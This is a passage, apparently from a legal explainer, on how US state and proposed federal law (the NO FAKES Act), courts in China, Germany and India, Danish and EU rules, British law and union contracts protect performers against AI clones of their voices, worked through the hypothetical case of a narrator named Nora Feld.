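The second condition is the hardest to predict. "All uses" describes no use in particular, but the exception for consistent uses could still protect the producer. Daily Journal's *California enacts new protections against digital replicas created by generative artificial intelligence* explains that the exception could save broad descriptions generally. Fixing a mispronounced word in an old episode would probably fall within the exception, and an advertisement for diet pills probably would not. A court could reasonably decide either way on a new season. It has the same character and tone, which favours the producer, but Nora would argue that the producer hired her to perform particular episodes, and that replacing her for a whole season is not consistent with that contract.

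The third condition is met because Nora had no representation. An agent who negotiated her fee would not have counted, nor would a lawyer who ignored replica rights. If a union had represented her under an agreement that expressly addressed replicas, section 927 would not have affected the clause, and she would have had to rely on the union's terms.

If Nora wins on all three conditions, the producer can no longer use the clause as permission for the new season. The rest of her contract remains in force, including any promise to work exclusively for the producer. Section 927 provides no damages, so she needs another claim, such as breach of contract or the right recognised in *Midler*, to recover money.

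The table compares these contract laws with the laws against unauthorised replicas.

| | Tennessee, ELVIS Act | California, AB 1836 | New York, S. 8391 | Contract laws in California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Any individual | People whose identity had commercial value at death | Performers who lived in New York at death | Anyone who contracts to provide personal or professional services |
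| Living or dead | Both | Dead, for 70 years | Dead, for 40 years | Mainly living |
| What counts as consent | Permission from the individual or, after death, the executor or heirs | Prior consent from holders of more than half the rights | Prior consent from the rights holders | A specific clause, or representation by a lawyer or union |
| Main exceptions | News, criticism, parody, some portrayals of real people | News, criticism, parody, documentary and biography | News, criticism, parody, documentary and biography | Uses consistent with the contract and the original recording |
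| Who can sue | The individual, heirs, or a record company with exclusive rights | Rights holders; for musicians, also the record company | Rights holders | No new right to sue |
| Remedies | Actual damages, profits, court orders; also a misdemeanour | $10,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater | $2,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater, plus profits; punitive damages possible | The clause is unenforceable for new replica performances |

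### New York's start dates and its advertising law

Secondary accounts sometimes confuse New York's laws. WashU Law's *Intellectual Property* attributes the state's contract law to Maine. New York's contract law took effect in January 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S. 8391 on 11 December 2025, and it took effect immediately, as the law firm MSK confirms. She also signed an advertising law that day, but its text set the effective date 180 days later, on 9 June 2026.

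The advertising law, New York State Senate's *S. 8420-A* (2025), requires advertisers to disclose any synthetic performer they know is in an advertisement. It gives voices little protection, because a recognisable clone of Nora does not count as a synthetic performer and audio advertisements are exempt. A radio advertiser could therefore replace her with an invented voice without disclosing it. Huamani (2026), in *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'*, reports that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA was the law's biggest supporter, while advertising groups objected to the cost and uncertainty of compliance.

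### Other laws passed in 2026

California followed in September 2026 with its own law, backed by SAG-AFTRA, requiring advertisements to disclose synthetic performers, according to Law360's *Calif. AI Law Requires Ads To Disclose 'Synthetic Performers'*. MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026) reports that the advertising industry called the burden on ordinary commercial speech "severe".

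Washington's new law is more useful against a cloned voice. From 11 June 2026, the state's existing personality rights also cover a "forged digital likeness", according to Cooley's *Washington State Expands Personality Rights Law to Cover AI-Generated Deepfakes* (2026). National Law Review reports that the term includes a copied voice and that the right passes to heirs. Hawaii's governor signed a bill in July against deepfakes, including imitations of a person's voice, according to Maui News' *Gov. Green signs bills targeting 'deepfakes'* (2026).

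MultiState's *Digital Replica Legislation in 2026 Expands Right of Publicity* describes legislative proposals that would go further by extending rights to as long as 100 years after death or requiring a lawyer for replica agreements. A December 2025 executive order could lead to a federal challenge to state AI laws, but Skadden's *Two Newly Enacted New York Laws Will Regulate Certain AI-Generated Images* (2026) suggests that the administration may not challenge laws on likeness rights and advertising disclosure.

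### Who enforces these laws

It is unclear how often anyone has enforced the new laws. The ruling for Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage against Lovo rested on New York's older statutes, so it offers little guidance on how judges will interpret the replica laws. The contract laws may also work without court rulings, because a producer whose lawyer spots a void clause can rewrite it.

New York's advertising law does not expressly give individuals a right to sue. According to McDermott's *New York's synthetic performer disclosure law*, the attorney general or another state authority will probably enforce it. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, which a large advertiser could treat as a minor expense. In Tennessee, Nora could sue for herself, but she would have to prove that the other side knew she had not agreed. Tennessee also guarantees no minimum award, so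 she might spend more on a lawyer than she recovered.

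## The proposed federal right: the NO FAKES Act

Whether Nora Feld can stop a clone of her voice currently depends heavily on which state's law applies. The Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe (NO FAKES) Act, a bill in Congress, would give every individual a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance. Its leading Senate supporters are Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican.

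The current bill, S. 4591, dates from 20 May 2026 and has a House companion, H.R. 8915. It is the fourth version in about three years, after a discussion draft in 2023 and bills in 2024 and 2025, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by voice vote on 18 June, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), and sent it to the full Senate six days later. The committee substituted its own text, which appears in the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026). The substitute keeps the original's structure but changes several details that matter to performers.

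### The case for a federal law

The US Copyright Office recommended a federal law in July 2024, in the first part of its report on copyright and AI. State laws differ widely, and existing federal laws each deal with only part of the problem. The Office wanted Congress to protect everyone during their lifetime, famous or not, against people who knowingly distribute unauthorised replicas. People could license the right but not sell it, and platforms that removed replicas would have some protection from lawsuits. The bill follows most of this advice, but it also protects people after they die. It lists exempt kinds of speech, whereas the Office preferred to let courts weigh the circumstances of each case.

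Supporters make a similar case. One of their main arguments, according to MusicRow's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act Toward Passage* (2026), is that one national rule would reduce litigation. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Blackburn said that unauthorised replicas threaten artists' livelihoods, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, and senators also warned about deepfakes of children. *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act*, from the RIAA, the record industry's trade group, adds that the bill would still let American AI companies compete globally. More than 16,000 people signed an open letter from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supporting the bill. TikTok and YouTube also back it, perhaps because it would specify what platforms must do to avoid liability.

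### What would count as a replica

The bill defines a digital replica as a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic" representation that is "readily identifiable" as a particular person's voice or appearance. This definition would exclude a human imitator such as Ula Hedwig, as well as a clone that sounds robotic. It does not require the software to have used the person's recordings, so a voice generated from a written description could count if listeners readily identified it as Nora's.

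The definition also covers a real performance, but only if an alteration materially changes its "fundamental character". Nora's publisher could probably correct one mispronounced word in her audiobook without creating a replica. The definition also excludes sampling, remixing and remastering that the copyright holder has authorised.

The committee added a limit for accidental resemblance. Suppose a company generates a low, slightly hoarse narrator from a description, and the result happens to sound like Nora. The company would not be liable for publishing it if the resemblance was "purely coincidental" and either Nora had no public recognition or her voice had no commercial value. Her voice has commercial value because publishers pay for it, but the company needs to show only one of the last two conditions, and most people have never heard of her. A customer who kept adjusting a voice until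 it could pass for hers could not claim coincidence, though she might struggle to prove this without the software company's records.

### Publishing a clone and supplying the software

The bill would make people liable for distributing a replica to the public. Training a general model on Nora's audiobook would not violate it, and neither would cloning her voice and keeping the clone private. Blackburn has presented the bill as a tool against online scams. It would cover a public advertisement that used a celebrity's cloned voice, but probably not a scammer's phone call to one victim in a relative's cloned voice, because that call is not public.

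An individual or an ordinary company is liable only if they know that the replica is unauthorised or deliberately avoid finding out. Someone who learns the truth later can escape liability by removing the material as soon as feasible. That would help a radio station that had trusted an advertiser's false assurance, but not Nora's publisher if it knew from the start that she had agreed only to corrections.

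Suppliers of cloning software would be liable only if their product met one of these conditions:

- Its primary purpose is to produce unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals".
- It has only limited commercially significant uses apart from that.
- Its supplier markets it for that purpose, or knowingly works with someone who does.

A general cloning service would normally meet none of them, and a safe harbour would protect its supplier from liability for replicas that customers publish. The same protection would cover Alibaba's free model, Qwen3-TTS. A model fine-tuned only on Nora's recordings and posted under her name would be much harder to defend.

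Lovo's clones of Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are a harder case. Lovo sold a general program with many voices, so the program as a whole would probably be lawful. The actors could argue that each voice was a separate product designed to copy one person. Lovo could reply that it never "specifically identified" Lehrman, because it called his clone Kyle Snow. That defence is unattractive, but the bill's wording could allow it. Lovo's promotional clips would be easier to challenge, because the company published them itself.

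### Licences and old contracts

Under the bill, Nora could license the right during her lifetime but not sell it. The committee added that her creditors could not take it if she went bankrupt. This would not solve the problem in the Lovo case, where the bankrupt party is the company that holds the clones.

A licence would have to be in writing and contain "a reasonably specific description of the intended uses". Nora would have to sign it herself. The original bill let an authorised representative sign for her, but the committee removed that option for living adults. Under California's *Labor Code section 927*, a vague clause can still be enforceable if a lawyer negotiated it, but the federal bill has no such exception.

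A living adult's licence would last at most ten years. After that, the producer could keep using recordings made under the licence, on the same terms. If Nora's clone narrated 40 novels during the ten years, all 40 could stay on sale, but the publisher would need a new licence to generate a forty-first. A licence for someone under 18 would need a court's approval and would last at most five years, or until they turned 18 if that came sooner.

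None of these conditions would apply to a licence under a union agreement "that addresses digital replicas". The bill sets no minimum standard for the agreement's terms, so even an agreement with weak protections could replace the federal limits.

The digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argues that the licence rules do too little for performers who sign with studios or record labels, as Complete Music Update (2026) reports. The criticism has merit because the bill sets no minimum pay and does not require independent legal advice. It also allows exclusive licences, so a narrator who needed work could give one publisher sole control of her clone for ten years. The ten-year limit is still better than a permanent licence, because she could renegotiate when it ended.

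Older contracts are a bigger gap, because the bill would not impose liability for a use covered by a contract signed before it became law. Nora's 2019 contract for the animated detective series gave the producer "all uses in any medium". If a court read that phrase to include a clone, she could not use the federal right against the new season, however vague the phrase is. If the court decided it did not, the exception would not protect the producer.

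### Rights after death

The right would last for ten years after death. Heirs could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after death. Each renewal would require a notice to the Copyright Office and authorised public use of the person's voice or likeness during the previous two years.

The committee made that second requirement much easier to meet. Keeping a recording on sale would count as use if the person's voice was readily identifiable in it. Nora's heirs could therefore keep the right in force by leaving one of her audiobooks on sale online, much as heirs can under Tennessee's ELVIS Act.

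The bill would also cover people who died before it became law. For someone who had been dead for at least ten years by then, the heirs would have 90 days from the law's effective date to register and would have to show authorised use in the two years before enactment. A famous singer's estate would probably have a lawyer watching for the deadline, but the family of a forgotten radio actor could easily miss it and would presumably lose the right.

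### Takedown and the limits of fingerprints

Section 230 of the Communications Act generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, with an exception for intellectual property. The bill would place the new right within that exception. Platforms could instead avoid liability through notice and takedown, which means removing material after a valid complaint.

Nora would have to identify the clip, say where it is, and state that she believes in good faith that it is unauthorised and that no exclusion applies. The platform would then have to remove it "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible", with no fixed number of hours. Sites built around user uploads would also have to remove later uploads that match the clip's digital fingerprint, an identifier computed from the file. This duty would start only once the platform had processed the notice, so copies already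 online by then would need their own notices.

A simple fingerprint for a clip of a cloned voice is a cryptographic hash, which converts the file into a short string of characters. An exact copy gives the same string, so the platform can recognise it. Changing even one bit gives a different string, so a copy saved in another format won't match. The bill lets platforms choose other methods, and audio-matching software can often recognise the same sounds after compression.

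Neither method detects a clip made from a new script. If the scammer types different words, the cloning system generates new audio, which may not match any part of the first clip. Many systems also include some randomness, so even the same script can produce different audio each time.

A platform could instead compare speaker embeddings, which represent the voice and depend little on the words. The two diet-pill clips would match, but so would Nora's real audiobooks and any clone she had licensed. An embedding therefore would not meet the bill's definition of a fingerprint, which must be unique to "a specific piece of material". The bill also imposes no general duty to monitor uploads. The swindler could generate new clips in seconds, and Nora would have to find each one and send another notice.

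She might do better to find the swindler. She could give a court clerk a copy of her notice and a sworn statement, and request a subpoena requiring the platform to identify the uploader. A judge would not have to weigh the evidence first. This process would help against fraud, but it would also let a politician seek the name of an anonymous satirist.

### Getting a clip restored

A user who thinks a platform wrongly removed a clip could send a counter-notice. It would have to include the user's address, telephone number and a physical signature witnessed in person by a notary. The user would also have to explain under penalty of perjury why the clip is lawful, and agree to accept a lawsuit in federal court.

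The platform could then restore the clip after at least 14 days, unless someone sued, but it would not have to. A parody of a candidate's speech, removed ten days before an election, would stay offline until after the vote even if the platform agreed that it was lawful.

Under the bill, anyone who knowingly misrepresents a material fact in a takedown notice, or fails to consider in good faith whether an exclusion applies, would owe at least $25,000. This gives record companies and celebrities a reason to check before they complain. But the same penalty would apply to counter-notices, and it is five times the $5,000 minimum for an individual who publishes an unauthorised replica. A cautious student might reasonably abandon a lawful parody rather than file a counter-notice and risk the larger sum.

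### What a platform could owe

The bill would let the person copied claim either a fixed sum or their actual losses plus the violator's profits, whichever is greater. The table lists the fixed sums for publishing a replica.

| Who published the replica | Fixed sum |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| A company that is not an online service | $25,000 per work |
| An online service that made a good-faith effort to follow the takedown rules | $25,000 per work |
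| An online service that made no such effort | $5,000 per display, copy, transmission or other instance, up to $750,000 per work |

Suppose a platform makes no good-faith effort and one clip appears there 200 times. The calculation is 200 × $5,000 = $1 million, which the cap reduces to $750,000. A platform that made a good-faith effort but still broke the rules would owe $25,000 for the same clip, one-thirtieth as much. (A platform that fully met the safe harbour's conditions would owe nothing.)

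The cap takes effect at 150 instances. Because each transmission counts separately, 150 plays of one clip might be enough to reach it. Oddly, with only four instances, the careless platform would owe $20,000, less than the careful one.

These sums would put considerable pressure on large platforms, but small ones may be at greater risk. A site built around user uploads would have 90 days to register an agent to receive complaints. If it failed to register one, courts would presume that it had made no good-faith effort. A volunteer running an audiobook forum might not learn of the requirement until someone made a claim.

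For Nora, the bill would make suing more realistic than it is under Tennessee's act, which guarantees no minimum award. A winning plaintiff would also recover reasonable legal fees, while a winning defendant would recover them only if the plaintiff had sued in bad faith. Nora would have three years to sue from when she discovered the violation or should have. Her claim over the diet-pill advertisement, which she heard 14 months late, would still be in time, though it is probably too late under New York's one-year limit.

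### Which state laws would survive

The bill would override state claims over digital replicas in "an expressive work", a term it does not define. It would preserve state replica laws that existed on 2 January 2025, and laws of any date on sexually explicit or election-related replicas. Tennessee's ELVIS Act and California's AB 1836 would therefore survive, but the bill would override Washington's 2026 law, at least for expressive works. New York strengthened an older statute in December 2025, so a court would have to decide whether those changes came too late to be preserved.

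The bill would therefore not create the single national rule its supporters describe. A film distributor would still have to check the older state laws, some of which protect the dead for longer or lack the federal exclusions. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a technology industry group, told Roll Call that the bill fails to deliver the uniform standard its sponsors promised. Performers, though, would benefit from the surviving state laws, because they could choose whichever claim was stronger.

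### The free-speech dispute

The bill exempts news and sports coverage when the replica is relevant to the story, as well as "bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody". It also exempts documentaries and biographical works, even partly fictional ones, unless they give the false impression that the person took part. Fleeting uses are exempt too. None of these exemptions applies to sexually explicit replicas, and labelling a clip as AI-generated is not a defence.

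Critics doubt that this is enough. Writing for the EFF, Mullin (2026) argues in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* that the bill would make lawful speech easier to suppress. Trendacosta (2026) adds in *Tell Congress* that it would create another layer of internet censorship without targeting the real privacy harms. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, has also objected. In committee, the Republican senators Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt raised concerns, and Cruz questioned whether the text protects parody enough. Alex Padilla, a Democrat, said the revised bill was substantially better but still needed work on the duties of streaming services, game developers and smaller platforms.

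The sponsors reply that the exclusions and the counter-notice procedure already address these concerns. Coons called the bill a "real compromise" after long talks with the affected groups. The committee also exempted generated or customised user content inside video games from the upload rules, which answers part of Padilla's objection.

The exclusions would probably protect most serious satire in court. But a platform has to decide about a clip long before a court does, and the bill makes removal the safer choice. Suppose a comedian posts a satirical speech in a president's cloned voice, and the president's lawyer complains. If the platform leaves the clip up and a court later decides it was not satire, the platform could owe a large fixed sum.

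One provision seems designed to help, but it does not cover a platform that believes the comedian's clip is lawful satire. A platform with a registered agent owes only actual damages if it reasonably believed that the material was not a digital replica, and it cannot reasonably believe that about a realistic imitation. Extending the provision to a reasonable belief that an exclusion applies would be a small change, and it would answer the critics better than a longer list of exclusions.

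### Blocked on the Senate floor

On 30 September 2026 Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Cruz objected, questioning whether the bill could apply to satire from sites like The Onion or AI-generated images like those President Trump shares, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which relays an account by Politico. Blackburn answered that the bill did not threaten free speech and targeted scams that would clearly be illegal offline. Coons said that it had already gone through hearings, technical review and committee votes, and called it the most "ready-to-go" AI bill there was. Cruz offered to keep working with Blackburn but did not withdraw his objection.

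Senate leaders could still schedule an ordinary vote despite an objection of this kind, but that takes floor time and usually 60 votes to end debate. Blackburn had also tried to include the bill in a larger package on children's online safety and limits on state AI laws. Negotiations over that package failed, and Raw Story reports that Cruz told Trump it had no realistic chance of passing the Senate. If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire, and the sponsors would have to introduce a fifth version.

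## How other countries protect a voice

While Congress debates the NO FAKES Act, courts in China and Germany have already awarded voice actors money for clones of their voices. The courts relied on general rights of personality, which protect anyone's identity, famous or not. Indian judges have protected celebrities, Denmark's government has proposed a specific law, and European data protection law treats a voice recording as information about the speaker. Britain has no general right in a voice, although actors are campaigning for one. For the narrator Nora Feld, these laws differ mainly in what she would have to prove.

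### Recognisable voices in China and Germany

A Chinese voice actor, identified in court only by the surname Yin, found that a text-to-speech app was selling her voice. She had never dealt with the app's operator. She had recorded for a media company, which owned the copyright in the recordings and gave them to a software company with permission to use and modify them. The software company used one recording to build a synthetic voice, which it sold through a cloud platform. The app's operator bought access through a reseller.

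The Beijing Internet Court ruled for Yin on 23 April 2024. Article 1023 of China's Civil Code extends the protection of a person's portrait to their voice. Yin had to show that the public, or people in her field, could connect the synthetic voice with her by its timbre, intonation and style of speaking. She did not have to be a celebrity. The media company's copyright was no defence, because owning a recording does not give a company the right to license an AI version of the speaker's voice. The media company and the software company had to pay 250,000 yuan, about $35,000. The other three companies owed no damages, because they had bought the voice through ordinary channels and were not at fault.

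On this reasoning, a publisher that owned Nora's recordings would still need her permission to clone her voice. Under the Civil Code's portrait rules, courts must also read a disputed licence in favour of the person portrayed, and either side can end a licence with no fixed term by giving reasonable notice. If courts apply those rules to voices, an actor who signed away "all uses" would be in a much better position in China than in California.

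The German case concerned Manfred Lehmann, who dubs Bruce Willis. A YouTuber used a clone of Lehmann's voice in two political videos that also promoted an online shop, and viewers recognised the voice. The YouTuber argued that he had bought a synthetic voice from a software provider and that the videos were satire. A Berlin regional court rejected both arguments on 20 August 2025. German courts derive a general right of personality from the constitution, and it covers imitation by software as well as by a human. A Hamburg court applied this right in 1989 to an advertisement that imitated the late comedian Heinz Erhardt. In Lehmann's case, the satire defence failed because the videos used his voice to attract attention, not to comment on him.

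Lehmann won €4,000, or €2,000 per video, plus legal costs. The judges based the sum on the licence fee the YouTuber had avoided paying. This kind of claim requires no proof of fault, so a customer who innocently buys a clone can owe money in Germany, whereas Yin's innocent buyers owed her no damages. But a hypothetical licence fee is a weak deterrent, because someone who clones a voice without asking and gets caught pays roughly what an honest customer would have paid. Nora's usual fee is also presumably lower than Lehmann's. Both cases are first-instance decisions, which other judges need not follow.

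### India's protection for celebrities

Arijit Singh, one of India's best-known film singers, sued several businesses in the Bombay High Court. Some offered tools that could convert any recording into his voice, and others used his name and image on merchandise or to promote events. Singh said he had avoided endorsing brands for years.

Singh's main claim was based on publicity rights, which Indian judges have developed without a specific statute. A claimant normally has to show that they are a celebrity, that people can identify them from the defendant's use, and that the use was for commercial gain. Singh also relied on performers' moral rights under Indian copyright law, which let a performer object to a distortion of their performance that harms their reputation. These rights suit an altered recording better than a new song in a cloned voice, because a new song does not necessarily distort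 anything Singh performed.

On 26 July 2024 the court ordered the defendants to stop. It held that offering a tool that turns any voice into a celebrity's, without permission, violates the celebrity's rights. This ruling goes further than the American proposals, which generally exempt software with substantial lawful uses. But it was an interim order, made to prevent harm before a trial. The court awarded no damages, and the defendants had not yet had a full chance to answer. The requirement that the person be a celebrity would exclude most narrators, probably including Nora.

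### Denmark's bill on realistic imitations

Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill on 8 October 2026 to ban the sharing of realistic digital imitations without consent. She hopes it can take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). The bill follows a broad political agreement from June 2025. The details below come from the Danish Ministry of Culture's earlier *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, which was planned to start on 1 July 2026. The final wording may therefore differ.

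The draft contains two new rights. Section 73a covers imitations of anyone's "personal physical characteristics", which include the voice. It protects foreigners as well as Danes, and lasts until 50 years after the year of death. Nora would have to show that the imitation was realistic enough for people to confuse it with her, but she wouldn't have to show that she was famous, that anyone made money or that the publisher acted deliberately. Section 65a covers imitations of an artistic performance, which under existing Danish law includes an expressive audiobook reading. But it protects only nationals and residents of the European Economic Area, so Nora would have to rely on section 73a.

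Both rights concern making an imitation available to the public, so neither would stop someone from cloning Nora's voice and keeping the clone private. Breaking section 73a would not be a crime, and she would have to seek compensation through the ordinary civil courts. The ministry mainly aims to get imitations removed faster. Once a clip is clearly illegal under Danish law, the EU's existing rules on illegal content require a platform that learns of it to act.

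The October bill would still allow satire, parody and political or social criticism, unless the imitation is misinformation that poses serious dangers to others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). The draft also exempts news reporting. Stampe admits that satire will be hard to separate from abuse and wants the courts to decide. Someone turned a photograph from her own profile into a video in which she appeared to speak.

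The draft's emphasis on confusion may create an unintended gap. According to its explanatory notes, an imitation clearly labelled as computer-generated will not normally cause enough confusion to fall under section 73a. The EU's AI Act requires such a label for many deepfakes. An advertiser could therefore label a clone of Nora's voice, as EU law requires, and then argue that the label removed the need for her consent. The NO FAKES Act avoids this problem by ruling out a label as a defence.

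### When a voice is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts what companies do with personal data, rather than giving people a right against imitation. Personal data means information about an identifiable living person. A recording of Nora reading under her own name qualifies. An unlabelled clip can also qualify if someone could work out who is speaking, and the notes to *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* apply the same test to imitations. Unlike the Danish proposal, the GDPR can therefore apply as soon as a company collects the recording, before anyone publishes cloned speech.

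Biometric data is a narrower category. It results from "specific technical processing" of a person's physical or behavioural traits and allows or confirms that person's unique identification. A speaker embedding probably meets this definition, because researchers train speaker encoders to tell people apart, but an ordinary audio file does not meet it merely because it contains a voice.

Article 9 of the GDPR sets stricter rules for biometric data only when it is processed to identify someone uniquely. A bank that verifies its customers by voice does this. A cloning company can argue that it doesn't, because it uses the embedding to generate speech. But if the company compares Nora's spoken consent with the reference recording to confirm that both voices are hers, Article 9 probably applies, and the company would normally need her explicit consent to run the check. A company that runs this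 check could therefore face stricter rules than one that doesn't.

Even outside Article 9, a company needs a legal basis for using the recording, such as consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Permission to correct misread lines in a novel would not cover a diet-pill advertisement. Nora could withdraw consent at any time, and the company would have to make this as easy as giving it. Withdrawal does not make earlier use unlawful, but the company must then stop any use that depends on her consent, and it must delete the data on request unless another legal basis applies. For a voice clone, that should mean deleting the embedding or fine-tuned model as well as the recording, and telling customers who received a copy.

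This protection has two large limits. A company can rely on a contract with Nora instead of consent if it needs the data to carry out that contract. She then has no consent to withdraw, and depends on the contract's terms. A publisher with 40 finished audiobooks would probably make this argument to keep them on sale. It is also difficult to remove one person's recordings from a general model trained on millions of hours of speech. The EU's data protection authorities said in December 2024 that whether such a model still contains personal data must be judged case by case, based partly on how likely it is that someone could extract the data.

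### What British law covers and misses

Britain offers performers a patchwork of older rights. The closest to the American *Waits* case is passing off, which protects a trader's reputation. The claimant must prove that they have goodwill among customers, that the defendant misled those customers, and that this caused damage. Rihanna won such a case against the clothing chain Topshop over a T-shirt with her photograph on it, because buyers were likely to think she had approved it. But a listener who does not know Nora's name can hardly think she has endorsed diet pills. *The War on Digital Replicas* (2026), an analysis by the law firm CMS, concludes that passing off rarely helps lesser-known performers or members of the public.

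Performers' rights don't depend on fame, and they let Nora control recordings of her performance and copies of them. If a company in Britain copied her audiobook to make a clone, the copying might infringe these rights. But as CMS points out, performers' rights may not cover a wholly new performance in the cloned voice. American copyright law has a similar gap.

Data protection law comes closest to filling the gap. Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so a private person can object to a company's use of their voice and claim compensation, including for distress. However, the law protects only living people and does not apply to purely personal or household use. The performers' union Equity also calls enforcement of copyright and data protection law "completely lacking" in *Protect Performers*, a Megaphone UK petition for new personality rights.

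### The British campaign for a new right

In a March 2026 report on copyright and AI, the British government accepted that the country has no general personality right. It proposed exploring ways to deal with unauthorised replicas, possibly including a new right, according to CMS. By late August it had promised a consultation on how to address the harms "while protecting legitimate innovation", which does not commit it to legislating.

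The Save Our Voices Now campaign wants a firmer commitment and is asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to give everyone in Britain legal ownership of their voice (Ben-David, 2026, *Matt Lucas among stars calling for law to protect against AI*). Its supporters include the actors Hugh Bonneville and Nicola Coughlan. Its founder, Peter Caulfield, started a parliamentary petition in July for "clearer, more enforceable copyright ownership" of one's voice. *Strengthen copyright laws on our voices* (Caulfield) cites the Danish proposal and American state laws as examples. The petition needs 10,000 signatures by 6 January 2027 to get a government response.

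In *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah describes a bill to ban creating a person's "digital twin" without explicit consent, even if no one publishes it. Her provisional definition requires the twin to simulate human appearance or "cognitive performance", so a clone that only reads scripts aloud might fall outside it. She planned to introduce the bill under the ten-minute rule, which gives an MP a short speech and rarely leads to a law.

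In November, the law firm Mills & Reeve called for a separate law on personality rights, according to Business Quarter's *Deepfake campaign demands stronger identity rights* (2026). On 30 November, Equity published an open letter to the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, signed by performers including Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet, Judi Dench and Stephen Fry. The signatories want rights that would let performers, politicians and the public object to unauthorised AI replicas, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026). Reports of the number of signatories range from two dozen to more than 6,000, presumably because some count only the well-known names.

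The signatories exaggerate when they write that "there are no protections in place", because data protection law already applies to many clones. The News International's *Why are British actors angry over AI companies?* (2026) reports that the signatories also accuse AI companies of "industrial-scale theft of artistic works to train their models". A right against replicas would not necessarily address that separate complaint.

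### Arguments against a new right

Some critics accept that deepfakes are a problem but object to using copyright to solve it. Bernt Hugenholtz, a law professor, called the Danish draft the right idea in the wrong legal framework. *Spørgsmål 26*, a question from the Danish parliament's culture committee (Kulturudvalget), takes up his criticism and explains the apparent paradox that the draft is meant to prevent sharing, while copyright traditionally encourages people to share and exploit creative work through licences and payment. The same objection applies to Caulfield's petition. A narrator who owns her voice like a copyright may be pressured to sign it away, and the Danish draft lets people transfer by agreement the right to use an imitation. However, she cannot sign away her GDPR right to withdraw consent.

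Free speech is a more serious concern. According to Kulturudvalget's *Spørgsmål 29*, the Danish think tank Justitia objected that the satire exception excludes misinformation, a term Danish law does not clearly define. As with the NO FAKES Act, this uncertainty could lead platforms to remove lawful satire.

The British government's worry about innovation is harder to assess. Patients who use clones of their own voices usually agree to the cloning, so a consent rule need not obstruct them. Giving people ownership of their voices could cause more trouble for those who naturally sound alike, a problem Judge Oetken raised in the Lovo case. A British law could avoid this problem by covering only computer-made imitations of an identifiable person, as the Danish draft does.

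Giving the data protection regulator more money may also be a cheaper reform. If the main problem is that nobody enforces data protection law against cloning companies, a new right that individuals must enforce at their own expense may change little, and funding the regulator could help more people. It would not help the families of dead performers, though, or, if the household exemption applies, a performer whose cloned voice appears in a private individual's popular video.

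### A clone made in Beijing and sold in Copenhagen

Suppose Nora lives in the United States, and a company in Beijing clones her voice from an audiobook. The company sells the clone, under an invented name, to an advertising agency in Copenhagen. The agency uses it in an online advertisement for diet pills that people also hear in Berlin, Mumbai and London. The table shows what Nora would have to prove under each law and how it might help her.

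| Law | What Nora would have to prove | What it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese personality right | The public or people in her field can recognise her | The Beijing company, if Chinese law applies |
| German personality right | Listeners recognise her | A licence fee for use in Germany, even from an innocent buyer |
| Indian publicity right | She is a celebrity and the use is commercial | Probably nothing |
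| Danish bill, if in force | Listeners could confuse the clone with her | Removal of the advertisement, and possibly compensation |
| GDPR | The agency is using data about her without a legal basis | The agency's copy of the clone and the advertisement |
| British passing off | She has British customers, who think she endorsed the pills | The advertisement in Britain, if enough people know her |

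A claim in Beijing would be harder than the Yin case suggests. When someone violates personality rights online, China's rules on cross-border disputes call for the law of the place where the injured person lives. A Beijing judge might therefore have to apply the law of Nora's home state. A British narrator could be worse off, because the judge might have to apply English law, which has no personality right.

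The GDPR covers the agency, which is in the EU, wherever Nora lives. It can also cover a foreign company that offers services to people in the EU or monitors them, but only when the company handles those people's data. That excludes the Beijing company, which is handling the data of a woman in America. If the NO FAKES Act passed and the advertisement reached American listeners, foreign companies could be liable under that law, as CMS warns, but Nora would still have to collect the money abroad.

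Her best target is the agency in Copenhagen, because she can find it, it has assets in the EU, and both the GDPR and the Danish bill could apply to it. Suing it might get the advertisement taken down and win her some compensation, but the original clone would remain on a server in Beijing, where the company could sell it to another customer.

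## Union contracts on replicas of actors' voices

Nora Feld could sue the agency in Copenhagen only after someone had cloned her voice and used it, but an actors' union can settle terms before the recording session. Since 2023 SAG-AFTRA, which has about 160,000 members, has negotiated rules on digital replicas with film studios, record labels, advertisers and game companies. Fortune (2026) reports that the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, called bargaining "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI. Although a union contract binds only the companies that sign it, he is right about speed. The union has already revised its film contract once, while the NO FAKES Act is still waiting for a Senate vote.

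### Consent in the 2023 film and television contract

In July 2023 SAG-AFTRA went on strike against the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the big studios. AI was one of the main issues. The strike ended in November, and members approved the new contract on 5 December by 78.33% to 21.67%, according to SAG-AFTRA (2023). The union's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023) gives the contract's term as 9 November 2023 to 30 June 2026.

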